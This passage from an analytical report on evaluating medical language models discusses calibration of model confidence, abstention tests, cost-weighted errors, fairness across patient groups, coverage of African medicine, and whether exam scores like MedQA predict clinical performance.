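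How well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy also depends on how the evaluator asks the question. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 8,742 items from 15 medical datasets, with no step-by-step reasoning. When the decision model JEV 1.13 chose among all the options at once, it gave 1,819 answers a probability of 100%, and 102 of those were wrong. The researchers then asked for a separate yes or no on each option and rescaled the "yes" probabilities to add up to 100%. JEV's overall accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy among its most confident 5% of answers rose from about 95% to over 99%. For another model, D3-27B, the same change lowered accuracy among its most confident 20% of answers from 97.9% to 91.5%.

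A simpler method is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, which works with any chatbot and gives a figure that users can understand. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, did this with six models on 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they used a second prompt to have the model rate its confidence in that answer from 0 (definitely uncertain) to 100 (definitely certain).

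| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6 | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6 | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7 | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6 | 0.092 |

Gemini 2.5 came second on accuracy but fifth on calibration, because it was overconfident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were the best calibrated, and the difference between them is too small to be meaningful. Boie and colleagues calculated the calibration error for each specialty and averaged the results. With only 100 answers per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an error of 0.02 or more by chance.

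The average also doesn't show differences between subjects. Across the six models, the mean error was 0.041 for dermatology questions and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Boie and colleagues suggest that dermatology may be better represented in training data and have clearer answers, but they didn't control for how hard the questions were.

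They also interpret an ECE of 0.10 as at least one confidently wrong answer in ten, which doesn't follow. A model that is always right but always states 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.10 and makes no errors. The researchers acknowledge that companies may train their models to use the percentage scale differently, so a gap between two models may partly be a difference in how they express doubt.

The third method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answer stays the same. This needs no access to probabilities, but it takes several times as much computation and can't detect an error that the model makes every time. In Freyer and colleagues' tests of decision models, Clef Flash gave the same answer to each of the 1,273 MedQA questions in all three runs, but its accuracy was 73.7%. Repetition is more informative for models that write text with some randomness, though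 they can repeat a mistake too.

Agreement between several models has the same problem. Some medical systems have models discuss a question until they agree. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) points out that the final vote is then unanimous whenever the discussion reaches agreement, so it gives no information about confidence. Models can reach the same unanimous result through a forced vote or by finding decisive evidence. The paper proposes checking instead whether the models' reasons support one another and whether the consensus survives counter-evidence.

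### Decision models on MedQA

The most detailed recent study of models' confidence on MedQA is by Freyer and colleagues (October 2026). The 13 decision models scored between 67.7% and 89.1%, and the 15 set-ups of text-writing models scored between 78.3% and 96.9%. The text-writing models were significantly more accurate in 168 of 195 head-to-head comparisons, and the decision models in 14.

But decision models are much cheaper and faster. JEV cost less than 3 cents per 1,000 questions and typically answered in a third of a second. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most accurate model, cost 86 cents and took 2.5 seconds. Decision models also return a probability with every answer. The table shows nine of them.

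| Decision model | Accuracy (%) | Brier score | Answers with probability of 90% or more | Share of those wrong (%) | Same answer in three runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 89.1 | 0.071 | 979 | 2.7 | 100 |
| Liquid d1 | 88.4 | 0.075 | 867 | 1.8 | 98.4 |
| JEV | 88.3 | 0.074 | 877 | 1.7 | 98.1 |
| Mercury Decide | 85.2 | 0.107 | 1,042 | 7.4 | 98.7 |
| Clef | 84.8 | 0.096 | 832 | 3.4 | 100 |
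| Solar Decide | 82.6 | 0.134 | 1,017 | 10.8 | 92.3 |
| Clef Flash | 73.7 | 0.163 | 486 | 9.7 | 100 |
| Solar Decide Flash | 72.9 | 0.178 | 752 | 12.8 | 96.5 |
| Kev 4B | 67.7 | 0.173 | 199 | 3.0 | 99.8 |

Mercury Decide and Clef have almost the same accuracy, but Mercury Decide's confident answers were wrong more than twice as often. JEV and Solar Decide both gave their confident answers an average probability of about 98%. JEV got 98.3% of them right, but Solar Decide got only 89.2% right. Kev 4B is the least accurate of the 13 models, yet its confident answers were more reliable than Mercury Decide's. However, Kev 4B was rarely that confident. Six of its 199 confident answers were wrong, so their true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%.

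A clinic might accept JEV's answers when the probability is at least 90% and have a person check the rest. On MedQA, the clinic would accept 877 answers, 15 of them wrong, and check 396, 134 of them wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol would get only 40 wrong without any checking. JEV lets fewer errors through, but only if someone has time to check almost a third of the answers.

Probabilities can also shift between runs. JEV chose the same answer in all three runs for 98.1% of questions, but returned the same four probabilities for only 44.6%. Its confidence changed by only about 1.5 points on average, but that could still move an answer from 91% to 89%, so the clinic would accept it one day and send it for checking the next.

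Freyer and colleagues ran each text-writing model only once and collected no probabilities, so the study doesn't show whether these models are better or worse at this. It also doesn't show how sure GPT-6.1 Sol was of its 40 wrong answers.

### Knowing when not to answer

Good calibration is most useful if a model can also decline to answer. MetaMedQA, a modified version of MedQA, tests this ability with some questions whose right answer is missing from the choices and others that nobody could answer. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues used it in a 2025 *Nature Communications* article and concluded that language models lack the metacognition (awareness of what they do and don't know) needed for reliable medical reasoning.

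*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reports rerunning all 1,373 questions on two OpenAI models, a small one from 2025 and a much stronger one from 2026.

| Measure | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| Brier score | 0.318 | 0.112 |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
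| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-4.1 nano would have had a better Brier score if it had given its own accuracy, 56.4%, as its confidence on every question. It would then have scored 0.246 (0.564 × 0.436) instead of 0.318. GPT-5.5 did better than the 0.128 it would have scored by the same method, so the claim that models lack metacognition is too sweeping for newer ones. But GPT-5.5 still failed to recognise almost half of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence was high even when it was wrong.

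Another approach is to remove facts from the question. Machcha and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini delete key details from questions in MedQA and a private question bank, and added a choice that let the model abstain. Human annotators reviewed a sample of the altered questions and thought the model should abstain on 77.6% of them. The model abstained on only 13.2% of those. When it did abstain, the annotators agreed 71.4% of the time.

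Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains without need, but 71.4% of its abstentions were justified, slightly less than the 77.6% expected if it abstained at random. These percentages fit a sample of only 49 questions, in which the model abstained seven times, five of them with good reason. The evidence that it abstained too seldom is fairly strong, but seven abstentions are too few to show how well it chose when to abstain.

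How often a model avoids wrong answers also depends on the wording of the alternative it is given. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removed the right answer from questions in MedQA, MedMCQA and a set of difficult cases from *JAMA*, and tested 17 models on them. On the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2 avoided the wrong answers a little over half the time when it could choose "None of the above". That rate fell to 25% when "I don't know" replaced that option, and to 20% when "I need assistance" did. When GPT-5.2 could choose either "None of the above" or "I don't know", it chose "I don't know" on fewer than 1% of questions.

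"I don't know" is an odd answer for a model that can identify the right treatment and detect that it isn't listed. This may explain part of the drop from one wording to the next, but not why the model then recommends a wrong treatment. Guo and colleagues also report that larger models have a bigger "humility deficit", the gap between accuracy when the right answer is present and the rate of rejecting every choice when it is absent. This partly results from how the gap is calculated. A tiny model that guesses has low accuracy, so its gap can't be large, and a growing gap doesn't by itself show that larger models reject wrong answers less often.

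These tests altered questions so that abstaining was the right response. Du and colleagues also added an "abstain" option to 2,501 ordinary questions of clinical judgment, which kept their right answers. JEV 1.13 declined 4.5% of them and scored 75.2% on the rest, compared with 74.9% on the full set without the option. If it had declined only questions it would have got wrong, its accuracy would have risen to about 78%. Kev 4B gained four points but declined almost a quarter of the questions. JEV's probabilities separate right from wrong answers on MedQA quite well, so they seem to contain information about uncertainty that the model doesn't use when it is simply given an abstain option. A probability cut-off set by the system's operators may work better.

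Besides answering or declining, doctors can order a test, ask the patient another question or call a specialist. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) separates asking for more information from handing over the case, because a single "abstain" option doesn't show which of the two a model would do.

### When some errors are worse than others

Even a perfectly calibrated model can make the more harmful kind of error. Flores and colleagues discuss this for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has a disease. Accuracy gives a missed case and a false alarm equal weight, although one is usually more harmful than the other. Relying on accuracy also means assuming that the disease will be as common among future patients as it was in the test.

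Here is an invented example. Two models screen 1,000 patients for a serious infection, which 50 of them have.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Infected patients missed | 30 | 5 |
| False alarms | 10 | 95 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 90% |
| Total cost, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm | 610 | 195 |

Model A is more accurate, but it misses most of the infected patients. Model B is better if a missed infection is more than 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm. A program that declared everyone healthy would be 95% accurate, which is also higher than Model B. McKinney and colleagues use a similar example to warn against using accuracy for rare conditions.

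If a clinic uses the same two models on 10,000 patients, only 50 of whom have the infection, Model A still misses 30 cases and Model B misses 5, but their false alarms rise to about 105 and 995 because there are many more healthy people. With a miss still counted as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm is about 705 for Model A and 1,095 for Model B, so Model A is now the better choice. If half the patients were infected, the accuracy ranking would reverse, with 69% for Model A and 90% for Model B.

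A model that returns a probability can adapt to different costs, because the doctor can choose when to act on it. If correct decisions cost nothing, it is best to treat a patient when the probability of disease is higher than

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1/21, or about 5%. This rule works only if the model's probabilities are accurate around that threshold. Flores and colleagues observe that a model can be badly calibrated elsewhere and still support the right decision. They propose a score that averages performance over a range of plausible disease frequencies, weights errors by how harmful they are and penalises misleading probabilities.

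Calibration results from MedQA are weak evidence of whether a model's probabilities are accurate near a threshold of 5%, because they concern the model's chosen answer, which has a probability of at least 25% when there are four choices. A doctor deciding whether to rule out a dangerous disease needs to know whether the small probabilities of the other diagnoses are accurate.

All wrong answers also score the same, though some would harm a patient far more than others. Diseases come up at different rates in an exam than in a clinic, because examiners choose questions to cover a syllabus.

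### What the same questions could show

Defenders of multiple-choice tests can reply that much of this is the fault of reporting, not of the tests. Boie and colleagues needed only one short extra prompt per question to measure calibration, and decision models return their probabilities at no extra charge. Fixed choices also make calibration easier to measure, because there is little doubt about whether an answer matches the key. Yet *Large language models in healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that only a minority of studies reported calibration.

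This reply is correct but incomplete. Anyone who publishes a MedQA score could add the ECE, the AUROC and the number of confident errors. Test makers could also have doctors rate how harmful each wrong choice would be. MedQA's test set has 3,819 wrong choices, so rating them would be a lot of work, but it would only have to be done once. The ratings would still depend on assumptions about the patient and what the patient's doctor does next, so they couldn't replace studies of harm in actual use.

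But good calibration on an exam may not carry over to other medical tasks. On MedQA, 98.3% of the answers to which JEV gave a probability of at least 90% were right, compared with only about 80% across Du and colleagues' 15 datasets. Their tasks included deciding how urgently patients need care and classifying recordings of fetal heart rate. On the recordings, JEV's accuracy was between 21% and 28%, while always choosing the most common category would have scored 53.5%. A hospital that set its cut-off using MedQA could let through roughly ten times as many confident errors as it expected, so it would need to check calibration again on its own cases.

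Confidence is even harder to measure in free text, which is what most people get when they ask a chatbot a medical question. A model can word the same diagnosis in several ways, so the probability of any one wording understates its confidence in the diagnosis. A written answer may also contain a diagnosis, a drug, a dose and advice about when to go to hospital, each with its own chance of being wrong. If the answer states 90% confidence, it isn't clear which of these the figure covers. An evaluator would have to split the answer into separate claims, get a confidence for each and have a doctor or a model mark them. The scoring would then no longer be cheap and automatic, which is what made multiple-choice tests attractive.

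## Does one average hide unequal results for different patients?

A model that scores 90% on an exam might score 92% on questions about men and 88% on questions about women. The overall score would be the same if it scored 90% on both. The overall score also doesn't show whether the model would change its answer if the same patient were Black instead of white, or whether the exam has any questions about diseases common where the patient lives.

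These problems need different tests. Comparing accuracy between groups of patients measures the subgroup gap. Changing only the patient's group in a question and asking it again shows how often the answer flips. Coverage can't be calculated from a model's answers, because it depends on which diseases, languages and local practices the exam leaves out.

### Gaps and flips

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, a set of fairness tests for language models, define the largest subgroup gap as the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy:

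largest subgroup gap = max(accuracy_g) − min(accuracy_g)

Here g stands for each group in turn. The answer-flip rate compares two versions of the same N questions:

flip rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[aᵢ ≠ a′ᵢ]

where aᵢ is the model's answer to item i in one version and a′ᵢ is its answer in the other.

A model can be equally accurate for men and women and still change its answers depending on the patient's sex. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions twice, once with a male patient and once with a female one. It gets 900 right in both versions, 40 right only for the man, 40 right only for the woman, and 20 wrong in both. Its accuracy is 94% for both sexes, so the gap is zero, but its answer changed on at least 80 questions, or 8%. The true rate could be as high as 10%, because the model may also have switched from one wrong answer to another on the 20 questions it got wrong both times.

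A gap in accuracy between patient groups is hard to interpret on ordinary exam questions, because the questions about each group cover different topics. Questions about women include pregnancy, and questions about children include rare inherited diseases. If a model scores lower on one group, the questions about that group may be harder. Asking the same questions about every group, with only the description of the patient changed, removes this problem.

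### HALF's results on MedBullets

Mekky and colleagues did this with MedBullets. They first made each patient neutral, replacing words such as "woman" and "his" with "person" and "their". They then described the same patient as a Western, Arab or Asian man or woman. The table gives the accuracy of eight models from 2024 and 2025 on the neutral version and on the lowest- and highest-scoring of the six groups.

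| Model | Neutral | Lowest group | Highest group | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 83.6 | 82.4 | 85.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 77.2 | 75.2 | 76.9 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 | 71.0 | 73.8 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 64.8 | 62.4 | 64.5 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.5 | 62.8 | 66.6 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 | 30.7 | 35.5 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.3 | 18.6 | 22.4 | 3.8 |

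No group scored lowest with every model. Arab women had the lowest score with Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 but the highest with the two larger Llama models. For six of the eight models, the lowest-scoring group was one of the three groups of women, which would happen by chance about one time in seven.

These gaps are small, and chance could explain most of them. The percentages are consistent with about 290 scored questions, slightly fewer than the full set, so Claude 4 Sonnet's gap is five questions and Llama 3.1 8B's is 14. Each gap is also the difference between the highest and lowest of six scores, so even an unbiased model would show one. If a tenth of the questions were toss-ups for that model, its gap would average about 2.4 points. Llama 3.2 1B scores no better than random guessing among five choices, yet its gap is as large as DeepSeek-V3's.

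Mekky and colleagues convert the MedBullets results into a fairness score between 0 and 1, which exaggerates the differences between models. The score depends on how far a model's accuracy moves from its accuracy on the neutral version, relative to the other models in the study. Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy moved by 0.8 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 1.5, a difference of about two questions, but their fairness scores are 0.81 and 0.36. Gains in accuracy also lower the score, and GPT-4.1's accuracy rose for five of the six groups and barely changed for the sixth.

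The paper doesn't report how often answers changed on MedBullets, but it does report this for a test in which models screened job applications. Adding a gender and ethnicity to the applications reversed between 9.1% (Claude 4 Sonnet) and 37.0% (Llama 3.2 1B) of decisions to accept or reject a candidate. The MedBullets answers could have changed at similar rates without producing a gap in accuracy between patient groups.

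### How many questions a reliable gap needs

McKinney and colleagues recommend that researchers plan separate analyses by age group, sex, race and ethnicity before they see the results. Planning matters because searching through many groups, like comparing many models, will turn up gaps that are due to chance.

Most exam sets are too small for such analyses. If 60 of MedQA's questions described patients from one group and a model got 90% of them right, the 95% interval would be about 7.6 points either side. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between two groups with accuracies p₁ and p₂, a researcher needs roughly

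n per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 comes from the 5% threshold and the 80% chance of detection. For accuracies of 90% and 85%, the formula gives about 680 questions per group. For 94% and 92%, a more realistic gap for a leading model, it gives about 2,550 per group, twice the size of the whole MedQA test set.

Giving both groups the same questions reduces the number needed. If d is the share of questions that the model gets right in only one of the two versions, the formula becomes

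n = 7.84 × (d − gap²) ÷ gap²

If the rate of disagreement, d, is 8%, as in the invented example, it takes about 240 questions to detect a five-point gap and about 1,560 to detect a two-point gap. At that rate, HALF's roughly 290 questions could reliably detect only gaps of about 4.6 points or more, and correcting for comparisons among several groups would raise that minimum.

Wang, Mercer and colleagues (2025) note in *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* that most fairness tests in medicine use small, hand-made sets of cases. Larger sets would help. Writing new versions of existing questions takes much less work than writing new questions, so a lack of material is a poor reason for not running a paired test on all of MedQA.

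### Does the patient's group change the answer?

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 MedQA questions, first as written and then with each of six added openings, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". The openings covered white, Black and Hispanic men and women. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons with the original question (20.3%).

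A fifth of the answers changed, but not all of those changes were due to race or sex. The models ran at a setting that makes their answers partly random, so some would have changed without any edit. The openings also clashed with some of the questions. In one, a 45-year-old white man "presents with a 25-year-old woman comes to the physician", which may make it unclear which person is the patient.

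Deb Purkayastha and colleagues also report a rate for each model, ranging from 16.0% for MedGemma 27B to 59.3% for OpenBioLLM 8B. These rates average 36%, so they can't measure the same thing as the overall rate of 20.3%. They may be the share of questions on which at least one opening changed the answer.

To tell how much of a flip rate is due to the patient's group, researchers need to know how often answers flip after an edit that shouldn't matter. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured this on 919 MedQA questions. They swapped the patient's gender in one version and had GPT-5.2 reword one sentence in another. Each edit changed about the same share of the text.

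| Model | Flips after gender swap | Flips after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen3 8B | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama 70B | 7.4% | 6.0% |

The difference is well within chance for the smaller model and barely statistically significant for the larger one, where it amounts to about 13 questions. Without the comparison, a reader would have attributed changes in 14.9% of the smaller model's answers to gender, when nearly all of them seem to come from a general sensitivity to wording.

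Yang and colleagues applied the same check to an earlier study that had reported racial differences in how models recommend pain treatment. They found five significant effects of race and gender, but in four of those cases harmless rewording had a matching significant effect. They also retested MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient cases with yes-or-no questions about what care to give, and found no effect of gender beyond that of rewording, but a test with only 100 cases could easily miss a modest effect. Rewording a medical case may also change its meaning slightly, which would raise the baseline and hide a real effect.

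A flip rate at the baseline doesn't rule out bias either, because it ignores direction. Suppose rewording moves ten patients towards more treatment and ten towards less, while describing the patients as women moves twenty towards less. The flip rates are the same, but women as a group get less care. Yang and colleagues show that a flip rate can miss a shift in one direction, though they used professional biographies rather than medical cases. When they changed a biography from male to female, the odds that Qwen3 32B assigned to "professor" over "nurse" fell by almost 40%. But the model usually favoured one profession so strongly that its final answer changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than after rewording.

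### When the answer should change

A model should sometimes change its answer when the patient's age, sex or ancestry changes. Lower abdominal pain in a young woman calls for a pregnancy test, chest pain on exertion is more worrying at 65 than at 20, and sickle-cell disease is more common among people with ancestry from certain regions, including much of Africa. A model that never changed its answer would be unsafe, so zero changes is the right target only on questions where the patient's group makes no difference.

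Yang and colleagues dealt with this by removing questions where gender matters clinically. They also removed questions that weren't about diagnosis, leaving 919 of the original 1,273. Mekky and colleagues describe no such filter and keep the same answer key for every version, so some of their altered questions may have the wrong key. Filtering makes changes in a model's answers easier to interpret, but it removes the questions on which a model could fail by ignoring the patient's sex. Testing for that error requires doctors to write a separate answer key for each version.

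In *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024), raters read pairs of questions that differed only in the patient's identity or circumstances, along with a model's answers, and said whether the ideal answers should differ. When raters thought the ideal answers should be the same, they reported more bias if the model's answers differed. When they thought the ideal answers should differ, their reports of bias showed no clear pattern. Health equity experts were more likely than physicians to say that the ideal answers should differ, so judgments about whether a patient's details should change the answer depend partly on who makes them.

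Medical opinion on race changes too. Doctors long used formulas for kidney function that gave Black patients a different result from other patients with the same blood test, but the formulas now recommended leave race out. A model trained on older textbooks could therefore change its answer about kidney function because of a patient's race, reasoning that once earned marks on an exam but that a doctor today would reject.

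### Diseases, languages and local practice

A model could pass every test above and still give poor advice to a clinic in Lagos, because MedQA's questions come from American exams. Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) built *AfriMed-QA* from African sources and told contributors not to use American exam material. The test has 15,275 questions in English, from 621 contributors in 16 countries, and covers 32 specialties. About 4,000 are multiple-choice, and 10,000 are the kind of question a member of the public might ask a local doctor.

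Olatunji and colleagues give several reasons why medical knowledge doesn't transfer perfectly. A rash looks different on dark skin. Cancer patients in many African countries reach a doctor much later than patients in the West, which affects what the doctor should do at the first visit. The right treatment also depends on which drugs and equipment a clinic has, and the right age for a vaccine may depend on when health workers can reach a community.

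Of the 30 models tested, GPT-4o scored highest on the multiple-choice questions, at 79%, which was 8.9 points below its MedQA score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.6 points lower than on MedQA, and the small model Gemma 2B scored 15.5 points lower. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which a clinic with a poor internet connection could run on its own computers, mostly scored between 40% and 60%.

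The drop may have a cause other than African medicine. The two tests have different questions, and there are no scores from doctors who took both, so AfriMed-QA may be harder or have more faulty answer keys. Models also did better on questions that mentioned African places than on those that didn't, which is some evidence against a lack of local knowledge as the cause. But Olatunji and colleagues observe that trainees wrote most of the questions with place names, which may have made them easier.

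AfriMed-QA scores have since risen. The *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) reports ten, the highest of which is 85.7% on the multiple-choice questions alone. That is close to what GPT-4o scored on MedQA a year earlier, so some of the shortfall disappeared as models improved generally.

AfriMed-QA doesn't test African languages, and many patients would not describe their symptoms in English. Results from other countries suggest that the effect of language depends on both the model and the language. In Lasik and colleagues' study, the small model MediPhi scored nearly twice as high on a Polish exam in English translation as in Polish. The leading models of 2025 did very well on the Japanese licensing exam, but Japanese has a great deal of text online, so this result is little reassurance for speakers of Hausa or Amharic.

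### Harms that accuracy by group misses

Accuracy broken down by patient group is a useful measure of fairness. If a model gives worse diagnoses when the patient is a woman, a paired test that changes only the patient's sex will show it, given enough questions, and is just as easy to score. But this detects only unfairness that turns a right answer into a wrong one, and many decisions about care have no answer key.

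In an April 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases. They presented each case with 32 different patient backgrounds, keeping the clinical details identical, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), published by Mount Sinai, where several of the researchers work, reports that the models recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients with high incomes and more often advised no further tests for patients with low incomes.

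*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* also reports that, in the same study, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ patients. These patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for the number of statistical tests.

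General sensitivity to wording probably doesn't explain these results, because it should add scans for poor patients about as often as for rich ones, not favour the rich across 1,000 cases. Some of the differences could still be defensible, since a doctor might reasonably keep a homeless patient in hospital who has nowhere to recover. It is much harder to find a medical reason why income should decide who gets a scan. The nine models are now at least a year and a half old, so the size of the effect may differ in current models. Some of the same researchers have since tested models on simulated cases in other specialties, for example in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) and *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026).

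The problem extends beyond American models and American categories. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* examined three Chinese models and found that Qwen recommended transferring uninsured patients more often and suggested that women needed less pain medication. When asked to invent cases for teaching medical students, Baichuan under-represented ethnic minorities more than the other two did. These tasks have no answer key for marking a single output wrong, so the bias shows only when researchers compare many outputs.

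Questions with fixed answer choices can still reveal some differences between patient groups. MedPerturb's yes-or-no questions cover whether a patient can manage at home, should see a doctor, or needs tests or a specialist. Researchers can count how often a model answers yes for each group without deciding which answer is correct, so the counts measure access to care rather than accuracy.

Tone is harder to measure, because it appears only in written answers. Pfohl and colleagues defined six kinds of bias for EquityMedQA, a collection of 4,619 questions designed to provoke biased answers. An answer can be inaccurate for some groups, use stereotyped language, leave out some people's experiences, accept a prejudiced claim in the question, explain a health gap without mentioning its social causes, or give one group less information or help than another. An answer that recommends the right drug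 can still do any of the last five.

EquityMedQA is a set of health questions designed to draw out biased answers. Health equity experts found bias in 12.6% of the answers that Google's Med-PaLM 2, a model now out of date, gave to these questions, compared with 3.0% of its answers to ordinary health questions. Physicians found bias in 14.1% of the EquityMedQA answers. Because the questions were designed this way, these percentages don't show how often bias occurs in everyday use.

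Human raters also miss some biased answers. Med-PaLM 2 repeated the false belief that Black and white patients differ in skin thickness, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged it. Most raters also accepted answers that recommended the old race-based kidney formulas. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini instead of human raters to look for stereotypes, and it flagged more than half of the 5,400 explanations it compared. No clinician checked those flags, and 62% of them fell into the category "Other", so many may be false alarms.

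## Do exam scores predict performance on clinical tasks?

A hospital choosing between two models can't easily find out which will give better advice about its own patients, so it may compare their MedQA scores instead. That makes sense only if models with higher exam scores also tend to do better at clinical work. Psychologists have long had terms for this problem, because tests of intelligence or depression raise it too.

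### What makes a test valid

Alaa and colleagues explain three kinds of validity with the example of the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire that measures how depressed a person is.

Content validity is how well the questions cover the whole subject. In 1982, a researcher compared a depression questionnaire with nine official criteria for depression. The questionnaire covered six criteria well and two in part, and left out agitation. A medical test with many questions about diagnosis and few about treatment would have a similar fault.

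Criterion validity is the degree to which scores predict an outside result, called the criterion. For the questionnaire, the criterion could be a psychiatrist's diagnosis. For MedQA, it could be the share of real patients a model diagnoses correctly.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Researchers cannot observe medical knowledge directly, so they look for indirect evidence. If MedQA measures medical knowledge, its scores should correlate with other measures of medical knowledge much more than with measures of unrelated skills such as programming. Many psychologists now treat content and criterion validity as part of the evidence for construct validity.

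Doctors' licensing exam scores predict their clinical performance to some extent. In 2014, Norcini and colleagues found that patients of foreign-trained doctors were somewhat less likely to die in hospital if their doctor had scored higher on the USMLE.

That finding doesn't carry over to language models. Doctors have all been through medical school and supervised training, so a high score is also a sign of broad study, diligence and experience. A model may have read thousands of exam questions and very few hospital notes, so its exam score may not predict its other clinical skills. Researchers have to measure the relationship again in models.

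### MedQA questions matched to hospital patients

Alaa and colleagues did this with records from a large academic medical centre. They classified the correct answer to each MedQA question as a drug or a diagnosis and looked up its code in a standard medical vocabulary. They then searched doctors' notes for ten patients whose "Assessment and Plan", the part with the doctor's conclusions, mentioned that drug or diagnosis. For the question about the man with painful urination, they would look for ten patients with chlamydia in their notes.

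They measured each model's accuracy on MedQA, its accuracy on the hospital cases, and a third figure that links the two:

α = P(correct on a hospital case | correct on the matching MedQA question)

If a correct exam answer guaranteed a correct decision about similar patients, α would be 1. The paper's preprint gives results for seven models. The last column of the table is accuracy on cases whose question the model got wrong. It is calculated from the other three columns as (r − mα) ÷ (1 − m), where m is the MedQA accuracy and r is the accuracy on hospital cases. This assumes that every question has the same number of cases.

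| Model | MedQA (%) | All hospital cases (%) | Cases whose question it got right, α (%) | Cases whose question it got wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75 | 36 | 45 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 71 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 61 | 37 | 49 | 18 |
| Chimera Llama | 60 | 45 | 48 | 41 |
| Biomerge | 57 | 36 | 49 | 19 |
| Llama 3 | 54 | 48 | 56 | 39 |
| Orpomed | 49 | 24 | 38 | 11 |

Every model did worse on the hospital cases than on MedQA. Alaa and colleagues compare α with accuracy on all hospital cases, find little improvement, and conclude that a correct exam answer doesn't strongly predict a correct clinical decision. But the figure for all cases includes the cases that α covers, which makes the difference look small. The last column gives a better comparison. PMY MedLlama was right on about 45% of cases when it had answered the matching question correctly and on only about 9% when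 it hadn't. Three other models show gaps of 27 to 31 points. For these four models, a correct exam answer was quite informative about how they would do on similar patients, although they still got more than half of those cases wrong.

The models' ranking on MedQA did not match their ranking on the hospital cases, however. The rank correlation between MedQA and hospital accuracy is about −0.04, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. Llama 3 was sixth of seven on MedQA and first on the hospital cases. With only seven models, chance alone could produce a correlation of almost 0.8 in either direction, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate relationship.

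GPT-4's result is especially hard to interpret because the model often gave no answer to the hospital notes, so its 28% reflects refusals or failures to respond as well as wrong decisions. If it declined regardless of whether it knew the subject, that would also explain why its α is barely higher than its accuracy on the other cases. The preprint is also inconsistent about GPT-4's exam result, ranking it first on MedQA in the text but four points behind PMY MedLlama in the table.

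Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that they matched questions to patients crudely. Two patients can receive the same drug for different reasons. A question whose answer is aspirin might describe a child with a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, while most notes that mention aspirin concern older people with heart disease. Matching on the patients' problems as well as the answers would be better and could produce a stronger relationship.

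The models are also several generations old. None scored above 75% on MedQA, while the leading models of late 2026 score around 95%. The experiment is most useful as a method that hospitals could repeat with current models.

Alaa and colleagues also compared the content of MedQA questions with that of hospital notes. They used software to pick out the medical concepts in each text, such as diseases, symptoms and drugs, and sorted the texts into 15 kinds of clinical situation. MedQA covered a range of situations but had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. The hospital notes contained far more concepts, many of them irrelevant to the decision. Examiners leave most irrelevant details out of MedQA questions, so answering them correctly doesn't show that a model can find the important facts in a full record.

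MedQA isn't unusual in this. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) examined 56 medical tests for language models and describes a widespread disconnect from clinical practice.

### Correlations across published studies

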